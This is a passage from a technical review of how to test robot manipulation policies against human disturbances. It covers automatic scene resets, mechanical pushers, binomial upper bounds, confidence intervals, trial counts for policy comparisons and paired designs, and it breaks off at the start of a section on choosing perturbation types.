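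Other systems were designed mainly to help robots collect training data or practise. *RADAR* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) plans the reset by reversing the steps of the original task. A robot that has put a cube in a box and closed the lid must open the lid before it can take the cube out. There is little evidence that this works on real hardware, because the simulator restored the scene in the measured trials, and the tests on a physical arm offer only examples of individual skills. Wang and colleagues also point out that failures compound. If the task and the reset each succeed 90% of the time, about 81% of complete cycles will work.

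In *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026), AI coding agents wrote the reset and scoring programs for eight two-arm stations. People supplied a few minutes of example successes and failures and gave feedback on the programs. The robots could then practise on their own. The grippers have a force limit, so a bad contact stalls the robot instead of breaking something. For difficult tasks, the reset sets up the hardest phase directly, for example by leaving the robot holding a pin above its hole. This makes practice efficient, but an equivalent mug test would start with the mug already in the gripper, so the tester could not slide it away during the reach.

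Zero2Skill, another 2026 project, also has robots gather their own training data. Jiang and colleagues group it with RADAR and ENPIRE because all three prepare resets for a task chosen in advance, whereas HALTER plans the reset after seeing where the trial stopped.

### Resets after a disturbance

AutoEval's and HALTER's reset rates come from trials that nobody disturbed. A tester who slides the mug makes the reset harder, because the mug may end up on its side, wedged against the rack or on the floor. A reset policy trained on ordinary trials will have few such scenes in its training data. HALTER could reset a toppled mug only if someone had recorded a skill for standing it up. Running the task in reverse doesn't help either, since it undoes only the robot's actions.

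Zhou and colleagues say that AutoEval does not currently support controlled robustness tests, such as changes to the lighting or camera angle, and that adding them could take major engineering work. A hand that reaches in at the right moment is probably harder to automate than those changes, which can stay fixed throughout a trial.

Retrying a failed reset helps less than one might expect. If resets worked 95% of the time, three independent attempts would all fail once in 8,000 trials. AutoEval's 24-hour run needed a person three times in about 850 trials, roughly 28 times that rate. Motor failures may account for some of those interventions, but retries are also far from independent, since every attempt will fail if an object has left the workspace.

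An adversarial tester produces such scenes much more often. If one slide in 20 left the mug where the arm couldn't recover it, an unattended station with a five-minute cycle would stop after an hour and 40 minutes on average. A station that stopped late in the evening might stand idle until morning.

Barriers around the edge of the table would prevent some of these stops, but they would also keep the arm from knocking the mug onto the floor, so the test couldn't measure how often that would happen without them.

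Automatic resets don't let a station run unattended if the test needs a human tester. In the mug test, both people have to wait while the robot resets the scene, which they could have done themselves. If the automatic reset took 68 seconds longer than theirs, as the HALTER figures may imply, the cycle time would rise from 4 minutes to just over 5. This would spare the tester some physical work, but under the invented prices used earlier, it would raise the cost of a trial by 25%, from about $9.70 to $12.10.

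Each trial would need less labour if the same two people looked after several robots. They have to be present for the disturbance, which happens during the one-minute run, but could move to another station while the first one scores the trial and resets itself. In principle they could serve four robots within a five-minute cycle. Each trial would then use about 2.6 minutes of labour instead of 8, and cost about $5.70. This assumes that the resets almost always work and that the lab can keep four robots busy. If a quarter of the resets needed help, as in the HALTER experiment, the two people would be called about once per cycle and have very little time to respond.

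### Machines that apply the disturbance

The robot could run unattended for longer if a machine applied the disturbance as well. Mechanical disturbances also make the trials more alike, which is useful once the lab has settled its test rules.

*Towards Standardized Disturbance Rejection Testing of Legged Robot Locomotion with Linear Impactor* (2023) adapts a machine from car-safety research that uses compressed air to drive a ram in a straight line into a target. Researchers normally use it to strike crash-test dummies or helmets, but with minor modifications it can strike a walking robot. They can vary the energy and type of impact by changing the ram and the striking surface. The surface can deflect and rebound after contact, and the robot has open space around it to stumble.

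The paper gives a linear fitting error within 0.1 metres per second. Because impact energy grows with the square of speed, an extra 0.1 metres per second raises the energy by about 10% at 2 metres per second and by 21% at 1 metre per second. The ram is probably still much more consistent than a person's shove, but the error describes the ram's motion and not its effect on the robot. The same blow may be harmless when both of the robot's feet are on the ground and knock it over in mid-step, so a repeatable test also has to control the timing of the impact.

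A pendulum would be a cheaper way to deliver a repeatable knock. Ignoring friction, its speed at the bottom of the swing is *v* = √(2*gh*), where *h* is the height of the drop. A weight dropped from 20 centimetres reaches about 2 metres per second, and a one-centimetre error in the release height changes that by only 2.5%. A latch could release the weight when the arm reaches a chosen position. But the pendulum can strike only along its arc, and someone or something has to lift it again after each trial.

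Neither machine is well suited to sliding a mug, which needs a controlled push over some distance. The camera slider in *Spatial Attention* can do this along a straight track. A second robot arm would be more flexible, because it could push the mug in any direction the rules allow. It could also start the push when the first arm's gripper came within 15 centimetres, and afterwards retrieve a mug that the first arm couldn't reach. A two-arm station like those in *ENPIRE* already has most of the hardware, as long as the policy under test needs only one arm.

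The second arm might collide with the first. The mug could also slip or tip when the second arm touched it, so identical pushes wouldn't always produce identical slides. The second arm would also appear in the policy's camera images, where there would normally be a hand or nothing. If the policy failed, the lab would need control trials in which the second arm entered the scene without touching the mug, to find out whether the push or the sight of the arm caused the failure.

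Without a tester, there is no human hand for the mug arm to hit. To measure the risk of hitting one, the lab could fit the pusher with a soft dummy hand containing a force sensor. The dummy could stay close to the mug after the slide, when a careful tester would pull away, but it wouldn't flinch as a real hand often would.

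## What can tens of trials show about a failure rate?

A dummy hand would let the lab count strikes, but the count may well be zero after 50 trials. The upper bound on the strike rate then depends on the number of trials without a strike.

### The bound from a clean record

Suppose the arm strikes the hand with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent. The probability of completing *n* trials without a strike is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 50 trials, this is about 0.5% if *p* is 10%, and 36% if *p* is 2%. Fifty strike-free trials are therefore strong evidence against a strike rate of 10% but almost no evidence against 2%.

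The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would have a 5% chance. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 and solving for *p* gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If the true rate is higher than this bound, a clean record happens less than 5% of the time. For small *p*, the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*, and the logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so the bound is close to 3/*n*. This approximation is known as the rule of three. Drug researchers use it to bound the rate of side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975.

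The table gives the bound for several sample sizes. The last two columns give the chance of seeing a rare failure at least once in *n* trials, which is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ for a failure rate of *p*.

| Trials | 95% upper bound if none fail | Rule of three | Chance of seeing a 1% failure | Chance of seeing a 0.1% failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| 20 | 14% | 15% | 18% | 2% |
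| 50 | 5.8% | 6% | 39% | 5% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% | 63% | 10% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 95% | 26% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 0.1% | over 99.9% | 95% |

Fifty clean trials can't rule out a strike rate of 5.8%, or about one strike in every 17 slides, which is too high for an arm that works next to people. To bring the bound down to 1%, the lab needs 299 clean trials, which take about 40 staff-hours and $2,900 at the invented prices used earlier. A bound of 0.1% requires 2,995 clean trials, or about 400 staff-hours and $29,000. Even lower bounds require other methods.

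Most published samples are at the top of the table. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* covers 113 papers on robot hands, of which 39 give the number of real trials per task or condition. The most common number is 10 and the median is 15. A robot that succeeds in all 15 trials has an upper bound of 18% on its failure rate. Another 19 papers report experiments on a real robot without giving the number of trials, so readers can't calculate a bound from their results.

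The pen-spinning hand described earlier completed all its disturbed trials. The upper bound on its failure rate is 5.8% for the task with 50 such trials and 26% for each of the two tasks with ten.

The 95% confidence level is a convention, and a lab can use another by replacing the 0.05 in the formula. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends the general formula over the rule of three for this reason. With 50 clean trials, the upper bound is 4.5% at 90% confidence and 8.8% at 99%. The lab should choose the level before the test, because the choice can change the verdict.

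*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) proposes an acceptance test for control software from an outside supplier. The test distinguishes the confidence level from the highest failure rate the buyer will accept, two numbers that are easy to confuse. The software passes only if the upper bound on its failure rate, calculated at the chosen confidence level, is at or below the rate the buyer accepts. If the buyer accepts at most 5%, the mug arm's 50 clean trials would pass at 90% confidence but fail at 95%, which would require 59 clean trials.

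### One failure in 50

A test plan that allows no strikes can easily reject a good robot. Suppose the lab needs to show a strike rate below 1%, and the arm's true rate is 0.5%. The arm has only a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a strike. Even an arm with a true rate of 0.1% would strike the hand at least once in about a quarter of such tests.

When one failure does occur, the bound rises. The calculation is the same as before, except that it now asks at what rate the arm would have a 5% chance of producing one failure or none:

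(1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05

For 50 trials the answer is 9.1%, compared with 5.8% for a clean record. Two failures raise it to 12.1%.

A lab that expects an occasional failure can allow for one in advance, but it then needs 80 trials instead of 50 for a bound of 5.8%, and 473 instead of 299 for a bound of 1%. It has to choose the larger number before the first trial. A lab that plans 50 trials, sees a failure and then adds 30 more has given itself two chances to pass. These formulas don't account for the second chance, but tests designed for repeated looks at the data do.

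The size of the jump is a reason to settle doubtful cases by a written rule. If the arm brushes the dummy's sleeve in one trial, counting that as a strike raises the bound by more than three percentage points. Going from 50 clean trials to 100 would lower it by less than that.

### Intervals for more common failures

The arm missed the rack in 6 of 50 trials, so the lab wants a lower limit as well as an upper one. The exact interval, also called the Clopper-Pearson interval (1934), applies the same reasoning to both limits. The upper limit is the miss rate at which six or fewer misses in 50 trials would have a 2.5% chance, and the lower limit is the rate at which six or more would have that chance. An interval built this way has at most a 5% chance of excluding the true rate.

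For the mug arm, the exact interval runs from 4.5% to 24%, so the arm might miss the rack once in 22 trials or nearly once in four. If a customer would accept a miss rate of 10%, this experiment can't show whether the arm meets the requirement. With 12 misses in 100 trials the interval would be 6.4% to 20%, and with 36 in 300 it would be 8.5% to 16%. Even 300 trials, which would take two people a week of half-days, leave an upper limit almost twice the lower one.

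Ordinary spreadsheet software has a function that computes the one-sided upper bound, so there is no need to solve these equations by hand. GS and colleagues give the bound as a quantile of the beta distribution, a standard family of probability distributions between 0 and 1. With *k* failures in *n* trials, the parameters are *k* + 1 and *n* − *k*.

Researchers also use three other intervals. The Wald interval, taught in most introductory courses, is the observed rate *p̂* plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*). It is unreliable when failures are rare. If none of 50 trials fails, the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%, even though the arm could still strike someone. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) advises against it for general use.

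The Wilson interval fixes most of this with a small change. It includes every rate *p* within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, but calculates the standard error from *p* instead of from the observed rate. A candidate rate of 5% has a standard error above zero even if no failures were observed, so the interval still has a reasonable width.

A Bayesian interval combines the test results with a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each failure rate was before the test. With a uniform prior, under which every rate from 0% to 100% is equally plausible, *k* failures in *n* trials give a beta distribution with parameters *k* + 1 and *n* − *k* + 1. The interval covers the middle 95% of that distribution.

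These are the two-sided 95% intervals for 50 trials:

| Method | No failures | 1 failure | 6 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 0% to 0% | below 0% to 5.9% | 3.0% to 21.0% |
| Wilson | 0% to 7.1% | 0.4% to 10.5% | 5.6% to 23.8% |
| Exact | 0% to 7.1% | 0.1% to 10.6% | 4.5% to 24.3% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0% to 7.0% | 0.5% to 10.4% | 5.7% to 23.9% |

All the methods except Wald nearly agree, and the choice among them matters much less than the number of trials. The upper limits in the first column are higher than the 5.8% calculated earlier because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% error on each side. For 20 trials without a failure, *Physical AI* gives a one-sided upper bound of 13.9% on the failure rate and a two-sided lower bound of 83.2% on the success rate, which corresponds to an upper bound of 16.8% on the failure rate.

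The methods differ more in how often their intervals miss the true rate, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) measured by simulation. In almost every case, the exact interval contained the true rate at least 95% of the time, as its construction guarantees. The figure for the Wilson interval was usually within 2.5 percentage points of 95%, but it dropped to 89% in the worst case, 11 trials with a true success rate of 95%. Robot tests are often close to that case, because they run about ten trials on a fairly good policy.

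The Wilson method also does worse as a one-sided bound than as a two-sided interval, as *Locally correct confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2021) points out. For 50 clean trials, the one-sided Wilson bound is 5.1%. If the true strike rate were 5.2%, the arm would produce a clean record about 7% of the time, and the bound would be too low each time. That exceeds the 5% error rate the method is supposed to have.

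The exact method errs in the other direction. *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* (2021) notes that statisticians often treat it as the gold standard but generally consider it too cautious unless the sample is large. Its guarantee seems worth a slightly high bound for a safety limit, but Wilson is fine for describing how often the arm misses the rack.

### Intervals in recent robot papers

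Some robotics papers from 2026 now include confidence intervals, though often in an appendix. *What is the Better Curriculum* (2026), a study of delicate grasping, compares a policy with and without an added "arbiter". The failure rate was 45% without it and 0% with it. The Wilson interval around the 0% extends to 16.1%, which corresponds to 20 trials. The arbiter clearly helped, but the 0% result is still compatible with a true failure rate of one in seven.

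*Noise-Invariant Spatial Encoding for 3D Manipulation Policies under Depth Corruption* (2026) ran 30 trials per task on a real arm. Its best result in gear assembly was 25 successes, with an interval from 66.4% to 92.7%, so the arm might fail on as few as one gear in 14 or as many as one in three.

*DuoBench* (Jülg, Bien and colleagues, 2026), a set of tasks for robots with two arms, shows the effect of sample size. It tested each policy on each task in 300 simulated trials but only 15 trials on the real robot. In a task where the robot passes a cube from one hand to the other, a policy called ACT succeeded in 10% of the simulated trials, with an interval of 7% to 14%, while a version trained on real data failed all 15 real trials. These results don't show that the success rate is lower on the real robot. A policy with a true success rate of 10% would fail all 15 trials about one time in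 five, and the Wilson interval for 0 of 15 reaches 20%.

Scores with partial credit need a different calculation because they aren't simple successes and failures. *SHAPE* (2026) awards points for completed stages on two of its six tasks. The variance of a score between 0 and 1 with mean *μ* can't exceed *μ*(1 − *μ*), so the paper uses that limit to compute a cautious standard error. This works for mid-range scores but, like the Wald interval, fails at the extremes, where a task with 20 perfect trials contributes no uncertainty. For totals of successes over 60 trials, the paper uses exact intervals, which don't have this problem.

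The Toyota Research Institute team prefers to show the whole Bayesian distribution. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* plots it as a violin, a shape that is wide at success rates that fit the data well and narrow at those that fit badly. *Memory Without Curation* (2026) follows the same procedure. Violins make it hard to overlook how uncertain an estimate from a small sample is. A reader can also see at a glance that a rate of 20% is much less plausible than 12%, which an interval from 4.5% to 24% doesn't show.

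### Getting a tighter bound from the same trials

The exact bound is too cautious because failures come in whole numbers. The bound moves in steps as the count goes from, say, six failures to seven, so its error rate can't be exactly 5% for every true failure rate. The method keeps the error rate at or below 5% for all of them, which makes it well below 5% for many.

*How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues, 2024) revives a rarely used method that removes the steps by adding a random number between 0 and 1 to the number of successes before computing a lower bound on the success rate. The resulting bound holds exactly 95% of the time, and no other valid bound is closer to the true rate on average. It improves on the exact bound most in small samples.

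They also calculate how tight the bound will be before anyone runs a trial, using the expected shortage, which is the average amount by which the lower bound falls below the true success rate. Since the true rate is unknown, they take the worst case. With 50 trials and 95% confidence, the worst-case shortage is 0.118, or about 12 percentage points. Choosing a confidence level and a tolerable shortage, then using their free software to calculate the number of trials, is a better way to plan a test than picking 20 or 50 out of habit.

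Vincent and colleagues checked the method on five simulated tasks after changing the colours of objects or backgrounds. They ran 1,000 trials of each task to estimate the true success rate closely, then computed 100 bounds, each from 40 trials. Depending on the task, 90 to 97 of the 100 bounds held, close to the intended 95. The raw success rate from 40 trials was too high about half the time, as expected of an unbiased estimate, so it is not a safe minimum.

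On a real arm, a policy that had learned to pour ice from a red cup into a sink succeeded in 38 of 50 trials with unfamiliar objects on the table. The randomized method gave a lower bound of 64.1% on the success rate, compared with 64.0% from the ordinary exact method. Depending on the random number drawn, the bound could have been as high as 66.2%, so this draw brought almost no benefit.

The random number becomes a problem when no trial fails. After 50 clean trials, the upper bound on the failure rate could fall anywhere from zero to 5.8%, depending on the draw. Half the draws give 4.5% or less, and one in twenty gives exactly zero. The method is still valid, because the bounds of zero fit within the 5% of errors it allows. But a lab could hardly publish an upper bound of zero on the rate of hand strikes after only 50 trials. Two labs with identical results would also report different bounds,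 and a lab that disliked its draw could draw again without disclosing it. The exact bound is a better choice when no trial fails, even though it is looser on average.

The same paper also bounds continuous measurements, which suits near misses. Suppose a sensor records how close the gripper came to the dummy hand in each of 50 trials. The method gives an upper limit on the share of trials that come within any chosen distance, and the limits for all distances hold simultaneously with 95% confidence. For 50 trials, each limit is about 17 percentage points above the observed share. If the gripper never came within two centimetres of the hand, the upper limit for that distance would be about 17%. If the lab had chosen two centimetres in advance and counted violations, the limit would have been 5.8%. The first limit is higher because the method covers every distance, so it makes sense to choose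 the distance that matters before the test.

### What the bound leaves out

The chance that this arm's strike rate is below 5.8% need not be 95%, because it also depends on how common low strike rates are among the arms the lab might have tested. In a hypothetical market where every arm has a strike rate of either 1% or 10%, a 1% arm produces 50 clean trials about 60% of the time, and a 10% arm about 0.5% of the time. If the two kinds are equally common, an arm with 50 clean trials has less than a 1% chance of having the higher strike rate. If 99% of arms have the higher rate, that chance is 46%, even though the bound calculated from the trials is still 5.8%.

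A Bayesian calculation gives a probability that the arm is safe enough, but the prior can largely determine the answer. After 50 clean trials, a uniform prior gives a 40% chance that the strike rate is below 1%. The Jeffreys prior, a common alternative that puts more weight on rates near 0% and 100%, gives nearly 70%. It also lowers the upper limit of the two-sided 95% interval from 7.0% to about 4.9%. A lab that states such a probability should say where its prior came from, and ideally base it on the records of similar arms.

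The bound also applies only to the conditions the lab sampled. Vincent and colleagues ran their ice-pouring policy a second time with another red object in view. It succeeded in 4 of 50 trials, down from 38, because it tended to move towards the right cup but often failed to grasp it. In the simulated tests, a change of colour seriously reduced performance in two tasks but hardly affected the other three, for no obvious reason. A bound from the first table setting would have been badly wrong for the second, and more trials in the first would not have helped.

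For the mug arm, the sampled conditions include the tester, the range of slides and when the hand withdraws. If half of the 50 slides went left and half went right, the 5.8% bound applies to that mixture. Each direction on its own has only 25 clean trials and an upper bound of 11.3%. The overall record is consistent with an arm that strikes the hand in 10% of left slides and no right ones. *VoLo* (2026) ran 42 real trials per system, three on each of 14 tasks. An interval computed from the total describes the average across those tasks. For any single task, three clean trials leave an upper bound of 63%.

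Finally, the formulas assume that every outcome is recorded correctly. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends that before interpreting a count of zero, readers ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm. If the tester notices only half of the arm's light touches on the dummy hand, 50 trials without a recorded touch give an upper bound of 5.8% on the rate of touches the tester notices and about 11.6% on the rate of all touches.

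Careful teams make scoring errors too. The Toyota team had people rescore about 27% of its nearly 2,700 real trials, and the new score disagreed with the original on success in 2.31% of cases. That hardly matters for a policy that fails 40% of the time, but in a test meant to show a failure rate below 1%, it could mean about seven wrong verdicts in 299 trials. Missing a single strike is enough to make a failed test look clean. A force sensor in the dummy hand would improve such a test more than another hundred trials scored by eye.

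## How many trials does a comparison need?

Comparing two failure rates takes more trials than measuring one, because chance affects both measurements. The arithmetic is the same whether a lab wants to know if policy A fails less often than policy B under the same perturbation, or if a single policy fails more often with the perturbation than without it.

### From a gap to a number of trials

Suppose the true success rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, their average is *p̄*, and all the trials are independent. The number of trials needed in each condition is

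*n* = [1.96 √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% Type I error rate, the chance of declaring a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 corresponds to 80% power. The formula gives 356 trials per policy for success rates of 60% and 70%, or equivalently for failure rates of 40% and 30%.

Halving the gap to be detected roughly quadruples the number of trials needed. The table shows this for a policy that succeeds 60% of the time, with staff time calculated at the pace of the mug test.

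| True success rates | Trials per policy | Staff-hours for both policies |
|---|---|---|
| 60% and 90% | 32 | 9 |
| 60% and 80% | 82 | 22 |
| 60% and 70% | 356 | 95 |
| 60% and 65% | 1,471 | 392 |

By coincidence, detecting a drop in the mug arm's miss rate from 12% to 6% also takes 356 trials per policy. That would cost about $6,900 at the invented prices. With 50 trials per policy, the chance of detecting the drop is less than one in five.

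Published samples are often smaller still. Suppose policy A fails in 2 of 20 trials and policy B in 6 of 20. B failed three times as often, but two equally good policies would split eight failures at least this unevenly about 24% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts. A 95% interval for the difference in failure rates runs from 5 percentage points in B's favour to 43 points in A's. Even if the true rates were 10% and 30%, 20 trials of each policy would detect the difference only about a third of the time. Reaching 80% power would take 62 trials of each.

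Kress-Gazit and colleagues give a similar example from their pancake task, where one policy had 15 successes and 3 failures and the other had 11 successes and 6 failures. Their Bayesian analysis could not rule out a difference of zero. When they multiplied every count by ten, the success rates stayed the same but a difference of zero was no longer plausible.

Readers often compare policies by checking whether their confidence intervals overlap, but *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* warns that this can hide real differences. If one policy fails 30 of 100 trials and another fails 45 of 100, their Wilson intervals overlap by about four percentage points. Yet two equally good policies would produce a gap of 15 points or more less than 5% of the time.

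Planning a comparison from the width of a single confidence interval causes the opposite problem, which is too few trials. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark, recommends at least 100 trials per task for resolving differences smaller than 10 percentage points, because 100 trials narrow the interval around one success rate to about ±10 points. But the uncertainty in a difference is about 1.4 times that in either rate, and 100 trials of each policy give only a 32% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 60% and 70%. For one small gap on a real robot, *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) estimates that even an ideal test would need about 500 trials to reach 80% power.

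### With and without the perturbation

To show that sliding the mug causes misses, the lab also needs trials in which nobody slides it. If the arm misses 12% of the time with the slide and 2% without, about 100 trials of each would give 80% power.

*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* proposes 40 trials per type of perturbation for ranking the types by severity. It recommends 101 trials with the perturbation and 101 without before claiming that a particular type does harm. Its example is a drop in success from 50% to 30%. With 40 trials in each condition, the ratio of the two rates would be 0.6, with a 95% interval from 0.34 to 1.06, so the perturbation might have had no effect.

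A difference between policies is also easier to detect when the task is neither too easy nor too hard. The Toyota Research Institute team aimed for tasks on which its policies would succeed about half the time, and it avoided scene changes that would make them fail from most starting scenes. A tester can adjust the strength of a perturbation in the same way. If both policies handle 98% of gentle slides, a faster slide may separate them in far fewer trials, as the twist did in the pen experiment.

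The stronger perturbation may also change which policy performs best. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* describes a simulated benchmark, Bench2Dex, where the best policy under ordinary conditions succeeded in about half its rollouts. Under combined perturbations, it succeeded in a fifth and was no longer the best. A lab that cares about performance under perturbation has to compare the policies in those conditions.

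Showing that one policy's success rate drops less than another's when somebody interferes takes even more trials, because the comparison depends on four success rates instead of two, one for each policy with and without interference. For success rates near 65%, detecting a 10-point difference between the two drops takes about 700 trials in each of the four conditions, or 2,800 in total.

The choice of perturbations can also favour one policy. Suppose a tester spends a week finding slides that defeat the old policy, and the lab then uses those slides to compare the old policy with a new one. The new policy will probably look better even if it has as many weaknesses, since nobody has searched for them. It would be fairer to spend the same amount of time searching for weaknesses in each policy and include the slides that defeat either one.

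### Starting both policies from the same scene

Some starting scenes are harder than others. A mug with its handle turned away may give both policies trouble, and if only one policy faces that scene, the comparison is unfair to that policy. Running both policies from the same scenes removes much of the variation caused by scene difficulty.

The analysis then uses only the scenes in which one policy succeeds and the other fails. If the policies are equally good, each should succeed in about half of these scenes. McNemar's test calculates how likely chance is to produce a split at least as uneven as the observed one.

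Suppose the lab runs an old and a new mug policy from the same 50 scenes, and the old one misses 12 times and the new one 4 times. An unpaired test gives a 5.4% probability of a gap at least this large between equally good policies. The paired result depends on where the misses occurred:

- If both policies missed in three of the scenes, the old one alone missed in nine and the new one alone in one. Chance would produce a split as uneven as 9 to 1 about 2% of the time.
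- If they never missed in the same scene, the disagreements split 12 to 4, which chance would match or exceed about 8% of the time.

Pairing therefore helps when the policies tend to fail in the same scenes. If *d* is the share of scenes in which they disagree and *g* is the gap between their success rates, the number of pairs needed for 80% power is

*n* = [1.96 √*d* + 0.84 √(*d* − *g*²)]² / *g*²

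*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* applies this formula to success rates of 50% and 70%. The comparison needs 37 pairs of trials if the policies disagree in 20% of scenes, 57 at 30%, 77 at 40% and 96 at 50%. The unpaired design needs 93 trials per policy, so pairing saves no trials at 50% disagreement. At 30%, the paired design takes 114 trials in total, about two fifths fewer than the 186 in the unpaired design.

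According to the survey, the literature doesn't report disagreement rates, so its 30% figure is an assumption. A lab could estimate its own rate from a pilot experiment, or plan for the number of trials an unpaired comparison needs and not count on pairing to reduce it.

In the mug test, pairing means repeating the slide as well as the scene. The lab can assign each scene a direction, distance and moment for the slide, and have the tester use them for both policies. Small differences between the tester's slides will create extra disagreements and reduce the benefit of pairing, which is another reason to use a mechanical pusher.

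*Where Predictive Supervision Goes Shapes What VLA Policies Learn* removed another source of variation, the random noise from which its policies generate movements, by giving every policy the same noise in corresponding trials. The experiment had 28 blocks, each with one instruction and one layout. All five policies attempted each block three times, for a total of 420 trials. Repeated attempts on the same layout aren't separate evidence about other layouts, so the analysis averaged each policy's three attempts and compared policies block by block. Each comparison therefore has at most 28 paired results, although each policy ran 84 trials.

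Pairing also works for perturbations. *LIBERO-MAX* (2026) ran 14 policies on 8,000 simulated cases, once without interference and once with a change during the task. It reports both the overall drop in success and the share of originally successful cases that failed after the change. Some cases also went from failure to success, so the statistical test checks whether the losses outnumber the gains by more than chance would explain. The benchmark keeps cases in which the robot never reached the point where the change would occur. A mug test should also keep trials that fail before the slide, because dropping them would leave a different set of scenes for each policy.

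### The Toyota protocol

Arkhangelskiy calls the Toyota Research Institute's study the most rigorous real-robot evaluation so far. The team divides its blind trials into bundles, each with one trial of every policy, in random order, from the same starting scene. The operator rebuilds the scene from a saved image between trials and changes it only when the bundle is complete.

*The Gaussian Is Enough* (2026) uses the same arrangement. In *Mulligan*, the list that matches anonymous labels to policies stays sealed until the session ends, and the paired tests include only scenes that both policies attempted in the same session.

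Without pairing, the Toyota team's 50 hardware trials per task, policy and condition give 80% power to distinguish a 50% success rate from a rate of about 77%. The team acknowledges that it may have missed smaller effects and that recreating the scenes so carefully slowed each trial. Like the pen-spinning researchers, the team did not measure how much results vary between training runs.

Comparing several policies creates more opportunities for a false result. With *k* policies there are *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs, or three pairs for three policies and 45 for ten. The team uses the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5% error by the number of pairs and therefore requires more trials. Distinguishing 50% from 70% with unpaired trials takes 93 trials per policy in a single comparison, about 125 with three policies and about 200 with ten.

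The team corrects for the comparisons within each task but not across tasks, because it considers the thresholds from a correction across tasks too strict. If two policies were equally good on eight tasks, a reader could have up to a one-in-three chance of finding at least one false difference. The same risk would apply to an adversarial test that compared two policies under eight perturbations and highlighted the perturbation with the largest gap.

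### What richer outcomes add

In a success rate, a robot that drops an apple at the last step counts the same as one that never moves. The Toyota team therefore also scored the share of milestones that each rollout completed. On five long tasks absent from the general training data, it compared a policy pretrained on many tasks with one trained on a single task. Success rates distinguished the policies on two of the five tasks, and milestone scores distinguished them on four. In apple slicing, for example, the pretrained policy always completed part of the job, while the single-task policy sometimes completed none of it.

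*Beyond Binary Success* also finds that progress scores distinguish policies in fewer trials than success rates do. For the mug test, a progress score could combine the evaluator's yes-or-no answers about whether the arm touched the mug, lifted it and placed it on the rack. Hand strikes need a separate count, because in a combined score, progress on the task could offset hitting someone.

### PhAIL's time-to-success curves

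Arkhangelskiy's PhAIL benchmark uses time as the richer outcome. A robot arm moved items from one bin to another under the control of four policies: OpenPI π0.5, GR00T N1.6, ACT and SmolVLA. Each policy ran about 35 episodes with each of four kinds of object: wooden spoons, towels, scissors and batteries. Software chose the next policy at random without telling the operator which one it was.

For each combination, PhAIL plots the share of items placed within any given number of seconds. If an item falls outside the workspace, its placement time counts as infinite, so the curve levels off below 100%. If time runs out while the robot is still working, the analysis records only that the placement would have taken longer.

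Arkhangelskiy compares two policies with a version of the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which finds the largest vertical gap between their curves for each of the four objects and averages the gaps. To estimate how large a gap chance alone would produce, the test pools the two policies' episodes and repeatedly draws two random groups from the pool. It draws whole episodes because the four or so placements within an episode share a starting layout. In checks where the policies shouldn't have differed, the test found a difference about 6% of the time on average, close to the intended 5%.

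SmolVLA was clearly the slowest, and five to ten episodes per object were enough to distinguish it from the others. The test separated GR00T from ACT with 80% power at 25 episodes per object, and OpenPI from ACT at 30. With four objects, that is 100 and 120 episodes per policy. Comparing success rates at 30 or 60 seconds did not reach 80% power for either pair with up to 30 episodes per object.

The data did not separate OpenPI from GR00T, and Arkhangelskiy predicts that separating them would take about 45 episodes per object. That may be an underestimate, because he estimated power by resampling his own data, which treats chance differences in that data as real. Samples of 30 episodes per object separated the two 63% of the time, even though the full data, with slightly more episodes, did not separate them.

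By contrast, he says a McNemar test to detect a five-point difference in success needs 600 to 1,500 paired rollouts per object, about 30 times as many. The formula printed in the paper gives 312 to 783 pairs, so he may have counted both rollouts in each pair to get the larger figures.

The two tests answer different questions. The gaps between the curves of the close pairs averaged 12 to 18 points, so one test is detecting a fairly large difference in timing while the other is detecting a small difference in success rate. If the success rates differed by 15 points and the policies disagreed in a quarter of scenes, McNemar's test would need only about 85 pairs. The curves contain more information than a success rate, but much of the thirtyfold advantage comes from choosing a five-point gap in success rates.

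The curve test also can't show which policy is better. ACT did well on quick placements but fell behind on slow ones, so its curve crossed those of OpenPI and GR00T. GR00T had the highest success rate within 30 seconds, at 51%, compared with 47% for OpenPI and 44% for ACT. ACT led when Arkhangelskiy calculated how often each policy would beat a human operator's time, and OpenPI led on average speed relative to the human. A lab has to choose the measure that matters for its purpose before it sees the results.

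Timing the mug arm from the video would show whether a slide makes the policy hesitate, even if the mug reaches the rack. But a curve can hide important differences between failures. ACT dropped 5.7% of items outside the workspace, the highest share of the four, but never needed a safety stop. SmolVLA dropped slightly fewer, but operators stopped it in 12.2% of episodes. A tester looking for dangerous behaviour would care more about the safety stops.

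### How many kinds of perturbation to try

So far the lab has known which perturbation to test. Suppose instead that the arm has a weakness to one of ten kinds of slide and never fails on the other nine, and that nobody knows which kind it is weak to. The lab has 50 trials, which it can divide among all ten kinds or concentrate on a few chosen at random.

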